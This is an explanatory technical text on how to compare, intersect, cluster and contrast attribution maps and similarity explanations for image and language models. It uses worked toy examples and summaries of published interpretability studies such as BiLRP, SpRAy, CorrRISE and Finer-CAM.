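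Suppose a model labels two photographs as cars, and we add up the pixel scores in each attribution map within four parts: wheels, headlights, windows and doors. The first car faces the camera, and its map is (4, 3, 1, 0). The second faces away, hiding its headlights, and its map is (3, 0, 2, 1). If nothing else in the pictures contributes, completeness means that the model's car scores are 8 and 6 points above the baseline.

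| Rule | Wheels | Headlights | Windows | Doors | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Points |
| Product | 12 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Points squared |
| Average | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Points |
| Overlap of the top two | In both | First only | Second only | In neither | None |

The average is high for evidence that is strong in either photograph, so headlights and windows get the same score, although the headlights did nothing for the second prediction. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found this problem in circuits, which are small sets of a model's components and connections that account for some behaviour. They averaged attribution scores over a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object was in which box. Of the connections in the resulting circuit, 28% also appeared in the separate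 circuits for both tasks, while 15% appeared only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. The mixed circuit still reproduced most of the model's behaviour on both tasks, so testing its performance did not show that most of its connections appeared in the separate circuit for only one task.

The product requires evidence in both photographs and gives extra weight to features that are strong in both. It scores wheels six times as high as windows, while the minimum scores them three times as high. Taking the square root of the product restores the original units, but it gives wheels 3.46 points, which is more than they contributed to the second prediction.

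### Overlap of the top-ranked features

Comparing only the top-ranked features discards their scores and makes it easy to overestimate how much evidence two maps share. The two cars share one of their top two parts, so their Jaccard index, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either, is one third. But two random sets of $k$ features out of $N$ share $k^2/N$ features on average, so two random pairs drawn from four parts would also be expected to share one.

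Recent work on language models accounts for chance overlap. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares the attention heads, components that pass information between words, that matter most for two tasks. It selects the top $k$ of $N$ heads for each task, with $k$ near the square root of $N$, so that chance alone produces an overlap of about one head. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares models before and after instruction tuning and calculates how often random sets would overlap as much as the observed ones. For sets of ten heads, 95% of random pairs have a Jaccard index of about 0.05 or less, while the lowest observed index for the model Qwen was 0.54.

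The overlap also depends on the cut-off. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) replaces a fixed $k$ with the smallest set of words that covers a given share of the total attribution, then varies the share. In the car example, the wheels alone cover half the total in both maps, so the overlap is complete. At three quarters of the total, the overlap drops to one third.

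Tied scores can also make two maps agree. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared the top ten attention heads in two trained versions of a small model. The overlap was high when they broke ties with a fixed rule and fell sharply when they broke them at random. Attribution maps are prone to this because every feature that matches the baseline gets a score of zero.

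### Splitting each map into shared and unshared parts

The minimum has a property that the other rules lack. If no score is negative, it splits each map exactly into a part that the other map matches and a remainder:

$$r_i = \min(r_i, s_i) + \max(r_i - s_i, 0), \qquad s_i = \min(r_i, s_i) + \max(s_i - r_i, 0)$$

The cars share (3, 0, 1, 0). That leaves (1, 3, 0, 0) for the first and (0, 0, 1, 1) for the second. The shared part is worth 4 points, which is half of the first car's evidence and two thirds of the second's. Subtracting one map from the other cancels the shared part, so the difference of maps is the difference of the unshared parts:

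$$(4,3,1,0) - (3,0,2,1) = (1,3,0,0) - (0,0,1,1) = (1,3,-1,-1)$$

A zero in the difference of the maps can therefore mean that a feature mattered equally in both cases or in neither, and only the shared part of the maps shows which is true.

Taking the plain minimum of two maps can mislead when scores are negative. If a feature scores 3 in one map and −2 in the other, the minimum is −2, which makes opposition in one case look like opposition in both. Multiplying the scores can also mislead, because −2 times −3 is 6, which makes shared opposition look like shared support. Both problems are avoided by separating support, $\max(r_i, 0)$, from opposition, $\max(-r_i, 0)$, and taking the minimum of each across the two maps. In the toy bird classifier, the maps for the crow class over shape, black and white are (3, 4, 0) for the crow photograph and (3, 2, −2) for the magpie photograph. They share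 support of (3, 2, 0) and no opposition. The crow photograph has 2 more points of support from black, and the magpie photograph has 2 points of opposition from white. These account for the difference between the maps, (0, 2, 2).

Rescaling the maps first changes the question. Dividing each car map by its total turns points into shares, and wheels then account for exactly half of the evidence in both. The first car's extra point for wheels disappears. Rescaling can even change which shared feature comes first. With the maps (8, 4) and (2, 3), the raw minimum is (2, 3), which simply copies the weaker map and puts the second feature on top. After rescaling, the minimum is about (0.40, 0.33), and the first feature is on top. The raw version suits questions about how much evidence two predictions share, and the rescaled version suits questions about whether the model weighed its evidence in similar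 proportions. (The order of the products never changes, because rescaling multiplies them all by the same number.)

### When the predictions differ

The minimum can also show evidence shared by two different predictions, but the result is easy to misread. The crow photograph's map for "crow" is (3, 4, 0), and the magpie photograph's map for "magpie" is (3, 1, 2). Shape has the largest value in their minimum, (3, 1, 0), even though it supports both classes equally and so doesn't help distinguish them.

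In the magpie photograph, blackness adds 1 point to "magpie" but 2 points to "crow", so on balance it counts against the label that the model chose. Maps of the margin show this by subtracting each feature's contribution to "magpie" from its contribution to "crow". The map is (0, 2, 0) for the crow photograph and (0, 1, −4) for the magpie photograph. The two photographs therefore share 1 point from blackness in favour of "crow", and the model labels the second one "magpie" because its white patches outweigh that point.

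### The same place or the same thing?

Two maps can have high scores in the same place for different reasons. Two portraits may both have high scores around the mouth, one because of a smile and the other because of lipstick. Two maps can also show the same evidence without overlapping, as when a wheel is on the left of one picture and on the right of another. Adding up scores within named parts, as in the car example, fixes the second problem but not the first. *Cluster Paths* (2025) makes a similar distinction between pixel attributions, which locate the evidence, and grouping images by the activity they produce inside the network, which can reveal what kind of evidence it is. A person still has to work out what the images in each group have in common.

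One reply is to compare learned features instead of pixels. The inner layers of a network compute features that can respond to a pattern wherever it appears. *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (2024) makes a pixel map for each learned feature in each of two images, weights it by how active the feature is in both, and displays the two combined maps side by side. A shared pattern can then show up in different positions. The method also limits the brightness of both maps by the similarity of the images, so two dissimilar images get faint maps instead of a spurious match. This guarantee needs features that are never negative, which ReLU units provide. (Models trained to score similarity directly go further, because they have a joint output to divide up.)

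One difficulty with learned features is that two maps may share few of them. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which features contribute to a language model's representations of truthfulness and of reasoning on the same prompts. The two representations shared fewer than about 40 features per prompt at any layer. By the final layers, about 460 features contributed only to reasoning and about 250 only to truthfulness. Overlap was also negligible unless both representations came from similar depths in the network, so a small intersection may partly reflect the choice of layers.

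The other reply is to move the feature to another image and check whether the prediction changes. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports this test on a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. For some horse photographs, the relevance maps mostly highlighted the lower left corner, where there was a tag crediting the source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which nobody had noticed. Cutting out the tag weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". This is much better evidence than two maps that highlight the same corner, because it shows that the tag can produce a "horse" prediction in a picture with no horse.

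### From two maps to thousands

The minimum becomes very strict as the number of maps grows, because a feature drops out if it is missing from even one map. A looser rule keeps any feature that ranks highly in a set proportion of cases. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied this rule to five language models and six tasks, with 1,000 examples per task, keeping the top 10% of components for each example. Components that recurred in at least 85% of a task's examples made up 60.8% of the average example's set, and those that recurred in every example made up 38.5%. When they ranked individual neurons instead, almost none recurred in 85% of examples.

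However, most of what the examples shared was not specific to the task. Disabling the components shared within one task reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's components did. For neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. The shared components play a role like that of the bird's shape, which supports every bird label. Li and Subramani also found less overlap between two attribution methods applied to the same task (a Jaccard index of 0.23) than between one method's results for two different tasks (0.56). Overlap between maps from different methods is therefore hard to interpret.

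Neither a strict intersection nor an average suits a class that the model recognises in several ways. Across all the horse photographs, the minimum would give the source tag zero, because four fifths of them have no tag, and the average would dilute it to about a fifth of its strength. Lapuschkin and colleagues instead grouped similar maps, using a procedure they called Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the steps. One computes a map $h_i$ for each image, usually shrinks it, and links it to its nearest neighbours with a weight such as

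$$w_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The eigenvectors of a matrix built from these weights give each map a few coordinates, and an ordinary clustering algorithm then sorts the maps into groups.

The horse photographs fell into four groups. In one, the maps marked horses and riders, and in another they marked hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. In the other two they marked the source tag, with portrait photographs in one group and landscape photographs in the other. The tag probably formed two groups because its position differs between the two formats, which is another case of maps marking the same content in different places. SpRAy also showed that a neural network trained on the same collection relied on the padding around aeroplane photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues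 had missed this when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by eye.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended the procedure to larger datasets. Delzer and Bender explain that clustering maps from deeper layers can help because a network tends to represent different concepts separately there. When background texture and a colour cast cover the same pixels, a heatmap cannot distinguish them, but clustering in a suitable layer can. In Delzer and Bender's tests, SpRAy performed poorly with complex features and with severe imbalance, where very few images lack the misleading cue.

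Clustering also works on tabular data. *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025) used simulated data in which one class contained the cases whose first two features had opposite signs. The attributions within that class formed two clusters, one for cases where the first feature was positive and the second negative, and one for the reverse. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) found two such subgroups with all three types of classifier it tested.

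Finding clusters proves little by itself, though. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) clustered attributions from many fitted models, then repeated the analysis with shuffled labels. This left nothing real to learn, but the procedure still found two clusters on average. Rai and colleagues compared their clusters with random splits. In seven pairs of task variants, neither variant's circuit worked on the other. Circuits from the clusters clearly separated the variants in four of these pairs, while random splits showed a boundary in two. For pairs with more similar circuits, clustering was not consistently better than chance.

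### Asking people for the common parts

People can also intersect the maps by eye. In *Reasoning with trees*, Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2024) gave 34 volunteers sets of five photographs, each with a version that highlighted the parts important for the class. The volunteers named the important parts common to the images, or answered "Not identified" if most of the images had none. Because they could recognise an object wherever it appeared, the task didn't require matching pixels.

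Three models, which the researchers had deliberately trained on skewed data, classified the photographs. In the first model's training data, every cat was on a cushion. In the second's, every dog appeared with a grid, and in the third's, every cat appeared with a human. The pictures of the other animal were ordinary in each case. The researchers' method divides an image into nested regions and hides each in turn. Its most successful version measures how far hiding a region moves the image in a ranking of images by class score. With these explanations, 18.8% of volunteers named the cushions, 46.9% the grids and 36.4% the humans. With Grad-CAM, nobody named the cushions or the grids, and nearly everybody said the common part was the animal.

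That answer may not always have been wrong. On ordinary photographs, the model trained on cats with cushions still recognised 84.8% of cats, so it can't have depended on cushions very heavily. The model trained on dogs with grids recognised only 37.8% of dogs, which makes the grids a fairer test. Yet even with the best method, more than half of the volunteers failed to name the grids.

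## How is a model's judgement that two inputs are alike explained?

Face verification, image search and document retrieval use similarity models, which give one score to a pair of inputs. An attribution method can divide that score directly among parts of the inputs. A classifier scores each input separately, so finding what two of its predictions share requires a rule for combining their attribution maps, such as taking the minimum or the product.

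Most similarity models have the same basic design. An encoder network turns each input $x$ into a list of numbers $e(x)$, called an embedding, and the model then compares the two embeddings. The simplest comparison is the dot product:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_m e_m(x)\,e_m(y)$$

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of the two embeddings by the product of their lengths, and some models use a distance instead. In a Siamese model, both inputs pass through the same encoder. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, has one encoder for images and another for text.

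### Which feature matched which

Suppose an embedding is a single number, the sum of two features. The inputs $x = (2,1)$ and $y = (1,3)$ then have embeddings of 3 and 4, and their score is 12. Multiplying out $(2+1)(1+3)$ gives one contribution for each pair of features:

| | $y_1 = 1$ | $y_2 = 3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 2$ | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 9 | 12 |

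An ordinary attribution method can hold $y$ fixed and explain the score as a function of $x$ alone. With an all-zero baseline, this gives the map (8, 4). Holding $x$ fixed instead gives (3, 9). These maps are the row and column totals of the table. Each adds up to 12, so together they count the score twice. Neither map shows that half of the score comes from pairing $x_1$ with $y_2$.

Here the table could still be recovered from its totals, because a one-number embedding allows only one table with those totals. With longer embeddings, different tables can have the same totals. Suppose two models compare the identical inputs $x = y = (1,1)$. The first keeps the features separate, with the embedding $(x_1, x_2)$, and the second merges them into one number, $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Both models give the pair a score of 2, and both produce the separate maps (1, 1) and (1, 1). But in the first model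 each feature matches only its counterpart, for 1 point each, while in the second all four pairs of features contribute half a point each. If the features were a beak and a tail, the second model would count one bird's beak as similar to the other's tail, and the separate maps would not show this.

### Multiplying relevance maps

For a linear encoder, $e(x) = Wx$, the split into pairs is exact:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i,j} \langle W_{:,i},\, W_{:,j}\rangle\, x_i\, y_j$$

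A pair contributes when both features are present and the encoder sends them in related directions. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, extended this idea to deep networks with a method they called BiLRP. It applies the layer-wise relevance propagation of Bach and colleagues separately to every number $m$ in the embedding, which gives a relevance $R_{im}(x)$ for each feature of $x$ and $R_{jm}(y)$ for each feature of $y$. It then multiplies the two maps for each embedding number and adds up the results:

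$$\text{BiLRP}_{ij} = \sum_m R_{im}(x)\,R_{jm}(y)$$

BiLRP multiplies the maps before adding them up. Adding them first would make two features appear to match even if they fed entirely different parts of the embedding. BiLRP also pairs every position in one picture with every position in the other, so a wheel on the left of one can match a wheel on the right of the other, which a product of two class maps would miss. In networks of ReLU units without bias terms (constants that each unit adds to its input), the pair scores add up to the similarity score.

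Following every pair of units through every layer would take far too much computation. The formula avoids this because it needs only one relevance map per input for each embedding number. The last feature layer of VGG-16, an image network, has 512 feature maps, so Eberle and colleagues still projected its output down to 100 numbers to save time.

BiLRP was tested against a known answer using a small network trained to count matching digits in two six-digit sequences. The network learned the task almost perfectly, so it was clear which digit pairs an explanation should credit. A simpler method that multiplies gradients found most of the matches but added spurious negative scores. BiLRP reduced these considerably, using a setting that gives extra weight to positive connections.

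Photographs have no such answer key, but the maps can suggest testable predictions. When Eberle and colleagues compared pairs of faces using the last feature layer of VGG-16, the similarity came from a few features such as the eyes or nose. An earlier layer used much more of the face. They suspected that the last layer had lost details needed to tell people apart, and trained simple classifiers on both layers to check. On a dataset of 605 people, accuracy was 62% with the earlier layer and 19% with the last one.

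### A baseline for each input

Integrated Gradients also extends to pairs, but it then needs two baselines, $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, worked this out for models that compare sentences. They started from four scores:

$$s(x,y) - s(\bar{x},y) - s(x,\bar{y}) + s(\bar{x},\bar{y})$$

This removes whatever each input would score against the other's baseline. Integrating along a straight line from each baseline to its input then divides the remainder among pairs of features:

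$$A_{ij} = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\Big[\sum_m J_{mi}(x)\,J_{mj}(y)\Big](y_j - \bar{y}_j)$$

Here $J_{mi}(x)$ is the average gradient of embedding number $m$ with respect to feature $i$ along the line. Möller and colleagues call the table of these averages an integrated Jacobian. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) points out that their method has the same form as BiLRP, a product of two matrices, but builds the matrices differently.

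The choice of baseline determines how much of the score the method explains. In the example with a score of 12, suppose both baselines are (1, 0), with an embedding of 1. The four terms then sum to $12 - 4 - 3 + 1 = 6$, so the method divides only half of the score. It gives 3 points to each pair containing $y_2$ and nothing to the pairs containing $y_1$, because $y_1$ equals its baseline value.

The pair scores add up to the whole similarity score only if the baselines score zero against every input. Möller and colleagues used a sequence of padding tokens, the blank fillers that bring texts to a standard length, and subtracted its embedding from all the others. They also replaced cosine similarity with the dot product, because a vector of zeros has no direction. These changes required fine-tuning the model again. The best model's cosine scores then had a correlation of 85.9 with a benchmark's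 similarity labels, compared with 87.6 without the changes.

Across 1,000 sentence pairs, the strongest 5% of token pairs added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. The standard deviation fell below 5% only when at least 78% of all token pairs were included. In one late layer, 38% of the pair scores were negative. A picture of only the few strongest matches can be badly misleading, because many weaker matches and mismatches can outweigh them.

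Most of these results concern intermediate layers rather than the words themselves. At layer 9 of the best model, 50 integration steps brought the sum to within about 0.005 of the score, but for layers nearer the input it had not converged after 2,500. By layer 9, however, each token's vector also contains information from the surrounding words, so a match between two tokens may partly be a match between their contexts.

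Some of the same researchers later analysed CLIP without retraining it (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024, *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*). They used a black image and padding tokens as baselines and accepted that the pair scores would add up only approximately. They tested whether the image patch with the highest score for an object's name lay inside the box people had drawn around that object. In a standard collection of captioned photographs, it did in 79.0% of cases, compared with 54.6% for the best competing method. When a photograph contained two named objects, the score between one object's name and the other object was negative in 65.6% of cases, so mismatches often lowered the similarity. About half of the clear failures involved scenes such as bathrooms and offices, where the same objects usually appear together.

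### Altering one image or both

Methods that don't use gradients hide parts of an input and record how the score changes. In the example, hiding $x_1$ lowers the score from 12 to 4, a drop of 8, and hiding $y_2$ lowers it to 3, a drop of 9. Hiding both lowers it to 1, a drop of 11. The two separate drops add up to 6 more than the joint drop, and this difference is the contribution of the pair. Isolating a match therefore requires altering both inputs and comparing the joint drop with the separate ones, because the joint drop also includes everything else the two hidden parts contribute.

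Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019), in *Why do These Match?*, compared altering one image with altering both. They saw two problems with altering both. It multiplies the number of model runs, because every altered version of one image has to be paired with every altered version of the other. The results can also conflict. If two garments match when both have a special button or both lack it, hiding the button in one lowers the score, but hiding it in both raises the score again.

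Their experiment used 20,000 pairs of fashion photographs and 20,000 pairs of animal photographs, half of them labelled as similar. They made maps of one image in each pair, then removed its pixels in order of importance (the deletion test) or added them to a blank image in that order (the insertion test). If a map is good, the similarity score should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion. The table gives the area under each curve for RISE, a method that hides random sets of regions.

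| Images altered | Fashion, insertion (higher is better) | Fashion, deletion (lower is better) | Animals, insertion | Animals, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 61.2 | 46.8 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| Both | 58.5 | 50.6 | 77.7 | 73.8 |

Plummer and colleagues concluded that altering one image generally works better than altering both. For fashion images, this held for all three methods they tried both ways. For animal images, altering both did better in four of the six comparisons, though by small margins. The test altered only one image, which probably favoured maps made the same way.

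In a user study, 59 people guessed which of two images the model had matched more closely with a third. For fashion images, they were right 66.0% of the time without any explanation and 56.7% with maps, although everyone who saw the maps called them helpful. Naming an attribute, such as "golden" or "striped", raised accuracy to 68.9%. For animal images, accuracy was 42.0% with no explanation, 53.8% with maps and 61.3% with attributes. Few people saw each version, so the exact figures are uncertain. A plausible reason for the pattern is that highlighting a whole necklace does little to show that it matches a ring because both are golden.

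Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, found an efficient way to alter both inputs. They hide random sets of image patches and caption tokens, then fit the resulting scores with a formula that has a term for each visible feature and each visible pair:

$$s(M) \approx a_0 + \sum_{i \in M} a_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} a_{ij}$$

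$M$ is the set of visible patches and tokens. Because CLIP encodes images and text separately, 1,000 altered images and 1,000 altered captions give a million scores from 2,000 encodings. A further setting favours altered images and captions with most features visible, since a mostly hidden photograph is unlike anything in the training data.

To test whether a method could match words with the right objects, researchers joined four images into one and wrote captions naming up to four of the objects. With four objects, methods that score features individually got 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.25 for random scores, while methods that score pairs of features got 0.81 to 0.92. This is direct evidence that separate maps lose the information about which word matches which object.

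The method of Moeller and colleagues got the top score, 0.92, but did poorly when Baniecki and colleagues used it to rank features for insertion and deletion. Baniecki and colleagues think this is because the method scores only pairs that link the image to the caption and ignores interactions within each input. Cosine similarity creates such interactions even with a linear encoder, because it divides by the length of each embedding, which depends on all the features of its input.

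Fitting all the pairs required more than a million similarity scores per explanation, whereas a single map takes about a second to compute. In one case, the strongest link was between the caption token "doll" and a part of the image containing the word "dollar".

### Regions that lower the score

A face-verification system accepts two photographs as showing the same person if their similarity score exceeds a threshold. Explaining a rejection requires showing what kept the score low. In *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*, Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2023) proposed CorrRISE, which draws separate maps of similar and dissimilar regions.

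CorrRISE darkens ten random square patches of one face, compares it with the unaltered second face, and repeats this with 500 different masks. For each pixel, it then calculates the correlation between the pixel's visibility and the similarity score. Pixels with a positive correlation go in the similar map, because the score tends to be higher when they are visible, and pixels with a negative correlation go in the dissimilar map. CorrRISE then does the same for the second face. It never masks both faces at once, because the face recognition system may accept two unrelated faces as a match when both are masked.

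For matching pairs, the similarity maps usually marked the eyes, nose and mouth, while the dissimilarity maps often marked backgrounds, hats and other things covering the face. When Lu and colleagues blacked out the most important pixels first, the system's accuracy fell faster with their maps than with those from six other methods. The area under the accuracy curve was 23.3 on a standard set of faces, compared with 30.0 for the next best method. They tested only matching pairs, because some of the other methods could not handle non-matching ones, so the comparison doesn't show whether the dissimilarity maps explain rejections.

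It is unclear what a correct map of dissimilar regions would look like. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) map both similar and dissimilar regions by gradually changing the pixels of one face to lower or raise its similarity to the other, then marking the pixels that changed most. They doubt that dissimilar regions always make sense, since it is hard to say where two different people's faces differ most, and they analysed only the maps of similar regions. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) instead changes the model so that it builds the overall score from the similarities of small patches, and these patch scores explain the result.

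### Similarity to a set of examples

Comparing an image with one other image shows what those two have in common, including accidental features. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, replaced the second image with two sets: a corpus $C$ of examples of interest and a foil $F$ to contrast them with. The quantity to explain is the average similarity to the corpus minus the average similarity to the foil:

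$$t(x) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\cos\big(e(x),e(c)\big) - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{v \in F}\cos\big(e(x),e(v)\big)$$

Once the corpus and the foil are chosen, $t$ depends only on $x$, so any ordinary attribution method can explain it. $t$ measures how far the embedding of $x$ points towards the corpus and away from the foil. Like the margin between two classes, it cancels whatever makes $x$ equally similar to both. But the map no longer shows which features of the corpus matched those of $x$.

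Lin and colleagues tested this on X-rays that a network had learned to sort into normal and abnormal. They added the pixels of an image in order of importance and measured the average probability of the corpus class. For images from that class, a RISE map of similarity to the corpus alone scored 0.701, about the same as a map of the image's similarity to itself (0.704). Subtracting similarity to a foil of random training images raised the score to 0.840. For images from the other class, the corpus map scored 0.497 and the self-similarity map 0.330, so the corpus helped even without the foil. Subtracting similarity to the foil raised the corpus map's score to 0.590.

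With CLIP, captions can replace both the corpus and foil images. With "This is a photo of a bee" as the corpus and "This is a photo of a flower" as the foil, the map picked out the bee. The method can't explain similarity to a corpus that the model has learned nothing about.

### Concepts instead of pixels

Recent work also explains similarity by which concepts the inputs share, rather than where they appear. In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) extract concepts with sparse autoencoders, networks that split an embedding into many possible components, only a few of which are active at once. Each component serves as a concept, which people interpret by looking at the image crops that activate it most. To measure a concept's importance, Roberts and colleagues subtract it from each of the two embeddings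 separately and add the resulting drops in similarity. Averaging this score over pairs measures the concept's importance for a group of images.

In nearly all tests on image collages, subtracting a concept kept embeddings closer to the normal range than hiding pixels did. A linear regression trained to predict similarity scores from 1,500 concept importances explained more than 87% of the variance on average. The importances therefore carry most of the information in the score, but they don't necessarily add up to it, because the regression learns its own weight for each concept. In text retrieval, *Xetrieval* (2026) similarly uses sparse features, which people can describe in words, to explain how a model represents documents.

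### Similarity is not support for a class

Pair scores can show which features of two inputs jointly raised their similarity. Whether those features support a particular class depends on how a classifier uses the embedding. Suppose two chest X-rays both have the embedding (3, 1), where the first number registers printed text and the second registers lung damage. Their dot product is $9 + 1 = 10$, so text accounts for 90% of the similarity. Text could still have no effect on the diagnosis if the classifier uses only the second number, though it could matter a lot if the classifier uses the first.

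Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. They found that the similarity between example pairs of COVID-positive X-rays came from text annotations on both images. A classifier trained on the embeddings reached 88.6% accuracy overall, with both classes weighted equally. But in the more varied of its two data sources, it labelled 40% of the COVID-negative scans as positive. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these errors to the text, which makes the two classes hard to separate.

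Even with a corpus of COVID-positive scans, annotations common to those scans would raise the similarity. A foil of COVID-negative scans with the same kind of annotations should cancel much of that effect.

Only a test of the classifier can show whether a shared feature influences a class. BiLRP traced CLIP's similarity between two pictures of garbage trucks to a logo in the corner. When Kauffmann and colleagues added the logo to every image in a test with eight classes of truck, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%.

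## How can two real images with different predictions be contrasted?

The simplest contrast needs only one photograph. Subtracting its map for class Q from its map for class P should cancel whatever supports both classes equally. Wang and Vasconcelos (2023), in *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions*, give the example of a truck, which shares every part with a car except the flatbed, so only the flatbed should remain after the subtraction.

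This often fails for similar classes, such as two species of bird, because both maps cover nearly the whole animal. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, trace the resemblance to the classifier's weights. Many image networks average each of their last feature maps over the image, then compute every class score as a weighted sum of these averages. At that layer, Grad-CAM uses the same weights up to a constant. Before it drops negative values, its map for class P is therefore

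$$M_P(z) = \sum_k w_{P,k}\,F_k(z),$$

where $F_k(z)$ is the value of feature map $k$ at location $z$ and $w_{P,k}$ is that feature map's weight for class P. Two classes with similar weights get similar maps on every image. On a photograph of a blue grosbeak, the maps for "blue grosbeak" and "grandala" were nearly identical, because both species have blue bodies and differ mainly in the colour of their wings.

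Similar maps needn't spoil the subtraction. Averaged over all locations, $M_P - M_Q$ equals the margin (leaving aside any constant terms in the scores), so a slight difference in the wings should remain once the body cancels. The trouble starts when one subtracts finished heatmaps, after Grad-CAM has dropped the negative values and a rescaling step has divided each map by its own maximum. Suppose three parts of a bird have these values:

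| | Body | Wings | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map for P | 10 | 7 | −1 |
| Map for Q | 8 | 6 | −4 |
| Exact difference | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Difference without negative values | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference after rescaling as well | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |

The tail is the strongest evidence for P over Q, but removing the negative values removes it too. Rescaling then cancels the body and turns the wings into slight evidence for Q.

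### Testing the subtraction on birds

To test whether the difference between two class maps marks the right places, researchers need classes whose real differences are known. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, used CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. Its annotators had recorded 312 attributes, such as a black crown, and marked the position of each body part. Kim and colleagues selected 191 pairs of species that differ in only one to three of seven parts. The fish crow and Brandt's cormorant, for instance, differ in the head and the wings. For each pair, they subtracted one species' map from the other's, took the absolute value, and measured how well the high values picked out the pixels of the parts that differ. A score of 100 would mean that all of those pixels ranked above all others.

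| Method | One part differs | Two parts | Three parts | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALM, trained by expectation-maximisation | 30.4 | 33.3 | 36.3 | 34.3 |
| CAM | 24.1 | 28.3 | 32.2 | 29.6 |
| CALM, trained directly on the labels | 23.6 | 26.7 | 28.8 | 27.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 12.0 | 15.1 | 17.3 | 15.7 |
| Plain gradient | 10.0 | 13.7 | 15.3 | 13.9 |

CAM, or class activation mapping, is the predecessor of Grad-CAM. CALM is Kim and colleagues' own method, and it changes the network itself. For every location $z$, the last layers output the probability that the decisive cue is there, $p(z \mid x)$, and the probability of each class if it is, $p(c \mid x, z)$. The map for class $c$ is the product of the two, and it adds up to the probability of the class:

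$$\sum_z p(c \mid x, z)\,p(z \mid x) = p(c \mid x)$$

Subtracting one class's map from another's therefore divides the exact difference between their probabilities among locations in the image. The cue locations aren't labelled, so the network learns through expectation-maximisation, estimating the locations and then training on those estimates. The same design did worse than CAM when Kim and colleagues trained it directly on the labels, so complete maps alone don't explain the improvement. CALM also lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of general photographs with 1,000 classes, from 74.5% to 70.4%, although accuracy rose slightly on the birds.

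Even the best score is far below 100, partly because the test assumes that the network uses every part the annotators listed as different. A network that tells two species apart by the head alone loses points for not using the wings. Kim and colleagues also blurred and rescaled the gradient-based maps, which may partly explain those maps' low scores.

### Contrasting the weights first

Zhang and colleagues' Finer-CAM subtracts the weights before drawing any map. It replaces the weights for P with $w_{P,k} - \gamma\,w_{Q,k}$, builds a single map from them, and only then drops the negative values. With $\gamma = 1$, the example above would keep its exact differences of 2, 1 and 3. The method needs the weights for Q but no photograph of Q.

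By default, Finer-CAM sets $\gamma$ to 0.6 and averages the contrasts with the three most similar classes. A feature that adds 10 points to the target class and to each of these three still counts for 4, so the map does not split the difference in scores among the features. The map also depends heavily on which class is used for the contrast. On a photograph of an Andean siskin, ordinary Grad-CAM marked the yellow neck and chest. Contrasting the siskin with a Patagonian sierra finch marked the wing, contrasting it with a canary marked the head, and contrasting it with a bananaquit marked the back.

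Zhang and colleagues covered the top 5% of pixels in each map and measured how much more the probability of the target class fell than that of its closest competing class. On a set of 525 bird species, this gap was 0.174 with Grad-CAM and 0.192 with Finer-CAM. Across five datasets, two networks and three kinds of map, adding the contrast widened the gap in 29 of 30 comparisons, usually by a similarly modest amount. This measure favours Finer-CAM because it is based on the same contrast that the method computes. The two methods performed about equally on the usual deletion test, which tracks only the target class. Finer-CAM also did not help when the classifier mislabelled the image or when the target class had no closely related classes.

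### Swapping regions between two photographs

A second photograph can show features that are missing from the first, which a contrast on one photograph can't do. For example, a photograph of a magpie can supply the white patches that the toy classifier's crow lacks.

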